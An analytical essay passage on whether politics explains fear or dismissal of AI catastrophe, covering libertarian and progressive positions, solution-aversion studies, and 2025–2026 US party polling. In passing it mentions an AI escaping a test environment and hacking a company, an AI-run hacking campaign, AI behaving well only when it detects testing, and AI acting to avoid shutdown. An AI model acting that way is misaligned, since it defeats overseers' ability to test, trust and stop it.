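But people who lean left and fear AI catastrophe aren't necessarily using AI as a pretext for their politics. The AI ethics community, the progressives who care most about discrimination and harmful speech in AI, has been among the fiercest critics of talk about extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues describe how researchers working on the harms AI already causes attacked the letter for giving too much attention to speculative risks. If the fear of catastrophe were progressivism in disguise, these researchers should have been the first to recognise and welcome it.

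A policy can also be judged without knowing why anyone supports it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was one of the main bills that AI safety advocates campaigned for. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Its sponsor was a progressive Democrat, which may help explain why it existed, but it did not regulate political speech, and a Republican could have proposed the same text. Tetlock designed the turnabout test for research, but it is useful here too. Conservatives and progressives should each reach the same verdict on the bill whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote it.

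Some accusations of this kind do not fit easily on the left or right. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes one critic who called AI safety "a totalitarian solution to an extremely improbable, practically non-existent risk". The same critic described it as a plot by America's financial elite and as Luddism, a hostility to machines. The survey dismisses these as attacks on character rather than substantial arguments. They still show how easily a critic can switch between attributing politically opposite motives to people without new evidence about what those people believe.

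### Libertarians who ask for regulation

People in the AI safety community often answer both accusations by saying that many of them are libertarians who want state regulation of AI despite their usual inclination. If so, this weakens both attempts to explain their fear by politics, because a libertarian outlook does not normally make people ask for more government, and a libertarian has no progressive agenda to hide.

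Named examples are easy to find but vary in quality. The most famous is Yudkowsky, who called in *Time* in 2023 for governments to stop large training runs worldwide, track chip sales, and be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. His Extropian past is well documented, but it is thirty years old, so it is not very good evidence of his politics now.

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin are better examples. Mowshowitz, a blogger who opposes many American regulations, from shipping laws to limits on house building, argued for SB 1047 at length. Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distrusts concentrated power in governments and companies. He wrote in January 2025 that the world might need the ability to cut its available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency, although he would first try making companies and users legally liable for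 harm.

Elon Musk also supported SB 1047. He is hardly a progressive, but his politics are too changeable for him to be a clear example of a libertarian going against his instincts.

Robin Hanson, a libertarian economist, was also an Extropian and once shared a blog with Yudkowsky. He has debated AI risk with Yudkowsky since 2008 and remains unconvinced. The two came from the same small movement and reached opposite conclusions, which is strong evidence that Extropianism by itself does not produce fear of AI catastrophe.

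These examples show that some libertarians have asked for regulation, but a few prominent writers cannot show what share of the AI safety community is libertarian, or what share of those libertarians want regulation. The examples may also be unrepresentative, because libertarians who found the case for regulation unconvincing may have left the community or become accelerationists, leaving mostly those who changed their minds.

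Still, when someone reaches a conclusion their politics would normally lead them to resist, their politics is unlikely to be the reason. By Goldman's test, Mowshowitz's support for an AI law is better evidence than support from someone who likes most regulation and would probably have backed the bill anyway. It is only modest evidence, since he could be wrong for reasons unrelated to politics.

Torres answers one point well by noting that Yudkowsky wants to delay superintelligence, not give it up. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky said that enough should survive to rebuild, so that there was "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone can be willing to overrule the free market for the sake of a transhumanist future. The libertarian examples are therefore evidence against the claim that libertarianism explains the fear, but much weaker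 evidence against the claim that hopes of a technological paradise explain it.

People without those hopes want similar policies, which is a problem for that second claim. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and asks how a moratorium could work without some threat of force. Torres has spent years attacking the TESCREAL bundle, so this position did not come from it.

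### Can both accusations be partly true?

The left's and the right's accounts of the fear of AI catastrophe can both be true, because they mostly describe different people. The left's account fits some of the founders, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose fear of superintelligence grew out of hopes for it that they shared with other transhumanists. The right's account may fit some politicians and officials who already wanted to regulate the industry and see AI safety as one more reason to do so. Both accounts could also fit one person, who might want a posthuman future, vote Democrat, and trust experts in government to manage the transition. This is a fair description of some effective altruists, who like markets but also trust well-designed regulation, so neither "libertarian" nor "progressive" fully describes their politics.

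Neither accusation explains the whole community, partly because the people worried about AI include both Democratic officials with no Extropian past and Extropians who were not progressives. This variety makes it less likely that any one political outlook produced the fear. But the evidence would be stronger if these people had reached their views separately. The officials took advice from people in AI safety organisations, many of whom had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so a politically mixed group could still be repeating one small group's mistake.

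Tracing these influences would tell us more than counting political labels. If someone was worried before meeting the AI safety community, or became worried after working on AI systems, neither accusation gives much reason to discount their opinion. The critics have more of a point about someone who joined an effective altruism group at nineteen and adopted its priorities, even if that person has never heard of Extropianism and votes the same way as Gebru.

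## The case that dismissing AI catastrophe comes from a political outlook

Politics might also explain why some people are not afraid of AI catastrophe. People who loathe the usual remedies for a danger have a motive to decide that the danger isn't real. Psychologists call this solution aversion and have some experimental evidence for it. Many people would object to the best-known remedies for AI catastrophe, such as licensing laws and an enforced pause.

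### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tried to explain why American Republicans doubted climate change so much more than Democrats did. They suspected that many Republicans were reacting to the proposed remedies, most of which involve more government regulation.

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy response. Some saw a carbon tax or another form of regulation, and others saw a free-market policy, such as innovation in green technology. Duke University's press release on the study, *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), reports that 22% of Republicans who saw the regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least that much, compared with 55% of those who saw the free-market policy. Democrats' answers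 did not differ between the two groups.

A policy that nobody has adopted doesn't affect how fast the planet is warming. If anything, Republicans who trusted the market policy had a reason to expect less warming, since the policy might work. The most likely explanation is that Republicans found the forecast easier to accept when it didn't seem to require more government.

Liberals did something similar in an experiment on violent home break-ins. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

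Each experiment had only between 120 and about 200 participants. Once they were divided by party and policy, the groups behind the 22% and the 55% probably had no more than about 50 people each, so the true gap could be much smaller. The participants were also reacting to a short statement. Someone who has spent years studying a question may be harder to sway, or may just be better at justifying what they already want to believe.

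Larger surveys fit the theory. *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* (2013), by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and two colleagues, reports a survey of about 1,000 Americans. Belief in free markets strongly predicted rejection of climate science but not opposition to genetically modified food. So the free-market supporters rejected a finding that usually comes with a demand for regulation, but they weren't hostile to science in general.

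A survey like this can't show which belief came first. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy, especially among Republicans and independents, but they point out that dislike of the policies may have reduced the belief. People may also take both opinions from their party. Related research had suggested that conservatives are more receptive to environmental messages written in terms of conservative values, but a 2026 replication by Voit and colleagues, listed in FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, found that such messages did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. The replication changed the wording of the appeal, not the remedy, so it doesn't refute Campbell and Kay, but it suggests that large effects in this area may shrink when retested.

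Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, so a researcher can say how far a climate sceptic has departed from the evidence. AI researchers have no similar consensus on catastrophic risk, so a low estimate of that risk is not by itself a sign of bias. Researchers could detect solution aversion only if people's estimates changed with the proposed remedy.

### The libertarian route

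Libertarians and accelerationists are the people most obviously likely to dismiss AI catastrophe for political reasons. Few policies are less libertarian than a worldwide limit on computing power, enforced by governments. Andreessen has written that deaths caused by slowing AI are "a form of murder", as the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. Lovely notes that people in Andreessen's camp agree with the AI safety community that artificial general intelligence is possible, but expect it to bring a golden age. This is what solution aversion would look like, because Andreessen accepts nearly all of the safety community's account except the part that would call for government control.

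It is also what we would expect of an investor with money in AI companies, or of someone who had looked at the arguments for catastrophe and thought they were bad. Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* argues that machines have no drive to survive because they did not evolve, and that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis. Neither argument has a political premise, and both deserve an answer. The usual answer to the first is that a machine pursuing almost any goal would do better if nobody switched it off, so it could act as if it wanted to survive even though it did not evolve.

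Andreessen's politics, or his interests, seem to show in his demand for a testable hypothesis. He does not apply it to his own forecast that AI will make "everything we care about better". This clearly fails Tetlock's turnabout test, which would hold predictions of abundance to the same standard as predictions of doom.

Some people who want AI to go faster don't doubt the danger. Lovely's Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction "speciesist". Solution aversion can't explain their views, because they accept that humanity may disappear and deny that this would be so bad.

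A libertarian can oppose regulation without being biased about the risk. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 3%, but one thinks state control of computing would be a mild nuisance and the other thinks it would be the start of tyranny. The second could reasonably reject a law that the first supports, even though they agree on the risk. A study of bias would have to ask people for their estimates of the risk separately from the policies they want.

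### The progressive route

Progressives ought to like the proposed remedy, which is largely for governments to restrain rich companies. If they dismiss AI catastrophe for political reasons, the more likely causes are that the warnings come partly from technology executives and billionaire-funded groups, and that talk of extinction seems to draw attention away from discrimination and surveillance, as many in the AI ethics community fear.

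Dan Kagan-Kans made the fullest case that the left is making a mistake about AI in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in early 2026. He quotes four left-leaning magazines, *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, all making nearly the same claim, that chatbots only predict or rearrange text. He traces the idea to Emily Bender, a linguist who, with Timnit Gebru and two others, wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn its meaning.

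Kagan-Kans compares this dismissal to climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter to someone who doesn't know how it absorbs infrared radiation. He thinks "it just predicts the next word" is misleading in the same way, because a machine might need some model of the world to predict words well. He also points out that *n+1* forecast a stall in AI progress a few weeks before the new models Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 made AI much more useful.

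I think the comparison is fair for the style of argument, but it doesn't work for the evidence, because experts don't agree about AI catastrophe the way climate scientists agree about warming. It also treats two opinions as one. Whether language models understand anything is a question about meaning, while the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what a system can do, so a machine that understood nothing could still help someone make a biological weapon.

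Bender's argument came from a theory about language, not from politics, and it is so general that no improvement in the models could refute it. Linguists and philosophers can take such a claim seriously, but by Goldman's test it provides almost no evidence about the danger, because those who hold it would say the same about a harmless chatbot and a very dangerous one. Politics probably had more influence on how the argument spread. When four magazines repeat one linguist's view, they add no independent evidence for it.

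Kagan-Kans mentions a largely non-political cause of academic scepticism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told him that researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately moved to industry, partly because companies own the computers they need. Those who stay in universities are therefore more sceptical on average. People on the left tend to listen to universities and distrust companies, so they hear mostly from the sceptics.

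Lovely made a similar complaint two years earlier in a socialist magazine, writing that socialists "are ceding their seat at the table" because they won't think hard about what later AI systems might be able to do. His testimony is stronger evidence than Kagan-Kans's because he is criticising his own side. Kagan-Kans writes about the left somewhat as an outsider, in a newsletter that one critic calls "effective altruist".

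Catherine Bracy also criticises her own side. She runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI policy in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she says that anyone doing this work "has to admit" that dismissing AI as hype is common on the left. She argues that nobody can build a movement to control a technology after conceding that the technology doesn't matter.

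Other left-wing writers reject the charge. Gita Jackson, in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, argues that the real divide is between businesses, which have adopted AI, and workers, who mostly haven't. She wants people to ask who benefits from a claim about AI, and says a simple calculation is still simple when it is done billions of times. Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about technology and labour, replies in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that the left has led the fight against AI. He cites the Hollywood strikes of 2023, local campaigns against data centres, and laws to stop companies from letting software manage their staff. He suspects critics who call the left ignorant want to change the subject.

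Merchant's examples show that the left is fighting AI, but they are nearly all about harms that exist now. Kagan-Kans was complaining about a failure to think about future systems, so both can be right. Jackson's article supports Kagan-Kans more than it contradicts him, since it repeats the view he describes. Her question about who benefits is a good reason to discount what AI companies say about their products. But knowing who benefits doesn't settle whether the products are dangerous, and it can't explain why academics with nothing to sell are worried too.

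Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the fear that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. That gives progressives less reason to resent the subject. The experiments couldn't test whether money or politicians' time moves from one cause to the other, which may be what the AI ethics community minds most.

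Progressive politicians seem less dismissive than progressive writers. Bernie Sanders has repeatedly warned about AI, and he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have released a bill for a moratorium on data centres, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who ran for Congress on regulating AI, told Kagan-Kans that voters come to him worried about what AI can do. Writers have a more personal reason to be hostile, because AI threatens their jobs. May, in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, thinks this leads intellectuals and artists on the left to accept bad arguments against AI. If so, right-wing novelists and illustrators should be just as hostile, and the cause would be their occupation rather than their politics.

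### The reasons dismissers give

Many people who dismiss AI catastrophe say they reached that view by looking at the technology and its history. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make this case most carefully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which slowly changed nearly everything.

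Narayanan and Kapoor argue that after someone invents a method, people still have to build products with it and get others to use them. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in fields like medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators are careful. This would give people time to notice problems and fix them.

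They also argue that people can control a powerful system without making its goals match ours. Engineers already limit what dangerous machines can do, monitor them, and build in shutdown devices. And a company would not normally put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable on smaller tasks. A machine that took its instructions far too literally, such as one that would turn the world into paperclips, would have failed long before anyone gave it that much power. This argument is weak against a system that behaves well on the smaller tasks because it can tell that it is being tested. Companies might also skip these tests if a competitor did.

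AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects very rapid progress, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, and that control is enough without alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend). These three claims are about how machines and companies behave, and a conservative or a socialist could accept or reject any of them.

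People from both groups later published a list of points they agreed on. One was that a very capable general AI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that to happen, so their dismissal is mostly a forecast, and it could prove wrong in ways both sides would recognise.

Their recommendations do have a political side. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, by concentrating power. They are more worried about people using AI for terrorism, to undermine democracy, or for "extractive capitalistic practices that magnify inequalities", and they often favour making powerful AI more widely available. Many progressives would welcome the criticism of capitalism, and many accelerationists the wider access. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that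 the argument is not a case against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses, so a progressive could accept all of it and still want strict regulation.

A critic could accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of solution aversion, saying that they dislike concentrated power and therefore doubt the danger that would justify it. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, can't rule this out. They say openly that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, which suggests that its parts support one another and weren't derived in a strict order. But the historical evidence about electric motors would be the same if they had favored central control. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan writes of catastrophic risk that "we have work to do but we're on track", which isn't how someone in denial usually talks.

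Yann LeCun is the most prominent scientist who dismisses AI catastrophe. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that they lack a model of the physical world and cannot plan properly.

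This argument is about when human-level AI will arrive. LeCun expects it to come eventually from a different design, which he has founded a company to build, so his view of language models doesn't show that later systems will be safe. For that he relies on a separate claim, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate and that engineers can build limits into the goals of future systems. Bengio and Hinton doubt that anyone knows how to build such limits.

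LeCun clearly dislikes proposals to regulate AI. In November 2025, Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation after Anthropic reported an AI-run hacking campaign, and LeCun told him that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating him. But politics doesn't explain well why LeCun and Hinton disagree about AI risk. Both have publicly attacked the Trump administration's treatment of science, they come from the same small research community, and they have known each other since the 1980s. LeCun's commercial interest is a better reason to be suspicious of his views, since he worked for years at Meta, which released its models for free, and now sells an alternative to language models.

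Among less famous researchers, too, dismissiveness may have an explanation other than politics, which is unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Field's survey found that people who knew less about this research were more dismissive. Of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems that are better than their supervisors, 41% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Knowledge may lead to concern, or worried people may read more about AI safety. The correlations were also weak, with familiarity with safety terms accounting for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated.

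### Where the predictions fail

Solution aversion predicts that libertarians will doubt AI catastrophe more when the proposed remedy is state control than when it is something like liability insurance. Andreessen fits the prediction about state control, but the libertarians who call for regulation don't. These examples don't establish whether libertarians in general give lower estimates of the risk, or whether proposing a market remedy would raise them.

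Solution aversion seems to predict the wrong response from progressives. They should be among the quickest to believe in a danger whose remedy is to regulate billionaires, yet some of the firmest dismissals come from left-wing magazines. Distrust of the people giving the warnings and the threat to writers' jobs both explain this better. The theory could still fit if progressives picture a different remedy, in which the government licenses a few big companies and shuts out everyone else, and some of them do fear that. But anyone who can choose the remedy after seeing who is sceptical can make solution aversion fit any group.

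Conservatives' views on AI are no easier to predict. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, distrusts federal officials but wants strict limits on AI, and Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) notes that he has ended up agreeing with Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The article also puts Elon Musk and a large trade union on one side of an argument, with Nancy Pelosi and Andreessen on the other. A survey experiment on AI regulation, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likewise found that left-right ideology did not strongly predict which rules people wanted.

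None of this evidence tests whether people who like regulating companies talk themselves into fearing AI. Campbell and Kay's experiment gives that idea no support, because the Democrats in it believed no more in climate change when they liked the remedy. They may already have believed in warming so firmly that liking the remedy could add little. Most people's opinions on AI are much less settled, so a remedy they like could have more effect.

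## How voters and politicians divide over AI risk

Opinion polls can show whether ordinary people's views on AI follow their party, but pollsters often conflate four things: unease (a general feeling that AI is spreading too fast or doing harm), belief in catastrophe, support for regulation, and trust in the companies that make AI. A person can have any one of these without the others. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch says his main worry is that driverless trucks will take his job. Asked about keeping AI under control, he mentions the film *Terminator* and says he doesn't know where it will all end up. He is clearly uneasy, but his answers don't show whether he expects an AI catastrophe.

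### Unease

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center questionnaire, 2026). In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. The question isn't about any particular danger, so someone who dislikes chatbots and someone who expects extinction could give the same answer.

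In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the start of March 2026, 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one (The Washington Times, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which found a wider gap between the parties than Pew did. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. President Trump had been arguing against a slowdown, so Republicans who answered that question were close to judging him.

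A year earlier, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and asked how risky AI would be for society. They found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans gave one of the two most worried answers. The difference from the later polls may be due to the date, the wording, or both.

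### Belief in catastrophe

Few pollsters ask directly about extinction, but ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos did in the second week of October 2026. One third of Americans said the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

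More people agree that AI is a threat when the question is worded more loosely. An April 2025 poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). A threat to humanity's future could mean extinction, but also mass unemployment or widespread false information. The questions in the two polls are too different to show that belief fell or that the gap between the parties grew.

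Neither question measures concern, since people may want action now on a risk they wouldn't call "high". The same problem affects a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The risks they had in mind could have been anything from job losses to extinction.

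Focus groups give some idea of why conservatives doubt the danger. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions. In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's systems got out of a test environment and hacked another company. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants came to find plausible what they had seen as fearmongering.

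If that is right, the conservatives' doubts were at least partly about who was giving the warning. But the firm was looking for the most persuasive case for safety rules, changed other parts of the script between rounds, and gave no figures for the effect, so the finding is better treated as a hypothesis.

### Support for regulation

In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for regulation is therefore a poor guide to belief in catastrophe. Support also varies a great deal depending on the question asked.

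The smallest party gaps come from an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. The institute campaigns on AI risk and wants more regulation, so it had an interest in finding a bipartisan majority, but it published the full wording of its questions.

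That was an agree-or-disagree question, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster says, out of politeness or because it takes less thought. In an American experiment in the 1970s, about 60% of one sample agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of a matching sample agreed that social conditions were more to blame. This habit inflates support and hides some of the disagreement between parties. If a fifth of each party would agree with anything, only the answers of the other four-fifths can differ by party.

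The institute's question also combines two claims, so someone who thinks the risk is small but sees no harm in Congress dealing with it has no accurate answer, and "disagree" sounds reckless. The institute's three agree-or-disagree statements drew 82% to 86% support. Support ranged from 62% to 78% when it asked people to choose between an oversight policy and a lighter alternative, and from 59% to 71% when it asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal. The proposals also differed, so wording can't account for all of the difference in support.

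The table compares the institute's results with those of three other polls. One, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March.

| What people were asked | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that Congress should address the risk of losing control | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 87% | 82% |
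| Choose mandatory safety standards over no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% |
| Support a formal review of AI before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 64% | 66% |
| Agree that government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
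| Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 80% | 54% |

Republicans and Democrats differ little on particular safeguards but widely on the government's record. A Republican who wants companies to test their models may not want to say that a Republican administration is failing. Engagious similarly found that its conservative participants accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. The Associated Press and NORC also found little difference between the parties on how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important.

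The institute's figures have a weakness besides the wording. In its survey, worry about AI rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over, but Eom and colleagues, NBC, ABC and the Associated Press all found younger people more negative than older ones. The institute recruited its respondents through online panels that anyone can join, and weighted the results to match the population. The sample, or the phrasing of the question on excitement and concern, seems to have produced an unusual result, so the institute's party figures need support from other polls.

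Eichen and colleagues claim that Democrats and Republicans are "of one mind" on regulation, although their own figures show a 12-point gap. They say that party made no significant difference after controlling for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But ideology is a large part of what separates the two parties, so comparing only Democrats and Republicans who are equally liberal or conservative removes much of the difference between them. Borjas suspected the same mistake in the 2022 immigration experiment.

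### Trust in AI companies

The Harris Poll rates the reputations of America's best-known companies each year. In 2024, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026, the gap was 12 points, Axios reported, and it had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. These reputation scores can't be compared directly with the percentages in other polls. A company's reputation also depends on many things besides whether people trust it with a dangerous technology.

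Anthropic had a gap of only one point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic had spent part of the year in a public fight with the Trump administration, which may have won it sympathy among Democrats that other AI companies lacked. If Democrats had turned only against AI as a technology, they should have marked down Anthropic too. This is one company in one poll, but it suggests that people partly judge AI companies by which political side they seem to be on.

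Voters don't trust politicians much on AI either. In the October poll for ABC, 26% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. A month earlier, Republicans had a small lead on the same subject in a *New York Times* and Siena poll (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

### Whether the parties changed places

On unease, they did. The table shows the share of each party who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited.

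| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Republican lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | −1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | −7 |

With another year of data, the near-tie of 2025 looks more like the parties trading places than the new consensus that Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* described. Expectations about jobs changed in the same way. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, the figures were 68% and 75%.

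Democrats have also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, as Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows. In 2025, only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54% of Republicans. For the European Union, the figures were 54% of Democrats and about a third of Republicans. These answers probably reflect views of the president more than views of AI.

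The other measures do not show a reversal. Democrats and Republicans once trusted OpenAI almost equally, but a wide gap has since opened. Democrats already supported regulation more than Republicans did in April 2025, and the surveys that ask about it in general terms have found the same since. The University of Massachusetts and ABC polls on catastrophe were both taken after Trump returned to office in January 2025, so they can't show which party was more worried before then.

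The change in which party is more uneasy about AI roughly fits the change of government. Unease was 14 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2021, but 7 points higher among Democrats by June 2026. Of that 21-point swing, 16 points came after August 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. The gap had already narrowed by four points between 2023 and 2024, but a change that small could be partly chance. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, unease rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. News about AI that worries people in general should move both parties the same way, as it did then, but after 2024 they moved in opposite directions.

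Views shifted most among the people most attached to a party's outlook. Between 2023 and 2026, unease about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties barely changed. This is consistent with committed partisans following their leaders, but Democrats also had other reasons for unease. Young people, who lean left, are more likely to fear for entry-level jobs. Several of the richest people in AI had also become major Republican donors, and a Democrat could dislike the industry for that without copying anyone's opinion of the technology.

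Separating these causes requires an experiment. Researchers could show people the same warning about AI and vary only which party's leader it came from. If the warning's effect depended on the leader's party, that would be strong evidence that people take cues from party leaders.

Pew's 2025 international survey found that 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 42% felt both equally, according to Tech Brew. These are averages for whole populations, so they don't show whether left and right differ, or whether the American change of government made them change places. A country where the same party governed throughout would make a useful comparison. If its left and right had also changed places on AI, the American change of government would be a much less likely cause.

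### Politicians who warn and politicians who resist

American politicians on both the left and the right warn of disaster from AI. On the left, Bernie Sanders has repeatedly given such warnings, and Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, accused technology billionaires in his November 2026 victory speech of building bunkers while warning that their inventions could cause extinction. On the right, Steve Bannon wants strict limits on AI. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a law that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, has introduced legislation on testing AI for nuclear risks.

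Some Republicans were worried about AI risk before Trump's return, so their worry can't have been a reaction to his embrace of the industry. In April 2024 the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran worked with the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King on a plan to prevent AI from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

The resistance is more Republican, but it also includes Democrats. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and argues that slowing down would let China get ahead. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, led the effort in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Among Democrats, Nancy Pelosi opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Unlike Trump, Newsom did not dismiss the danger. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a milder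 law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans.

Cruz's proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation had little support. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, and the Senate removed it from a spending bill by 99 votes to 1. But senators had many reasons to let states regulate AI, including protecting children and musicians' livelihoods, so the vote is evidence of broad agreement about state power but hardly any evidence of their views on catastrophic risk.

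The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is more direct evidence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly America's highest-ranking military officer. The signatories' politics differ widely, so no single political outlook can explain why they all signed.

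The signatories' agreement is less independent than it looks. The Future of Life Institute, which also wrote the 2023 letter calling for a pause, organised the statement and had good reason to seek supporters from across the political spectrum. Many signatories presumably learned about the danger from the same few scientists. The statement still shows that conservatives and liberals can support the call for a ban without giving up their other beliefs.

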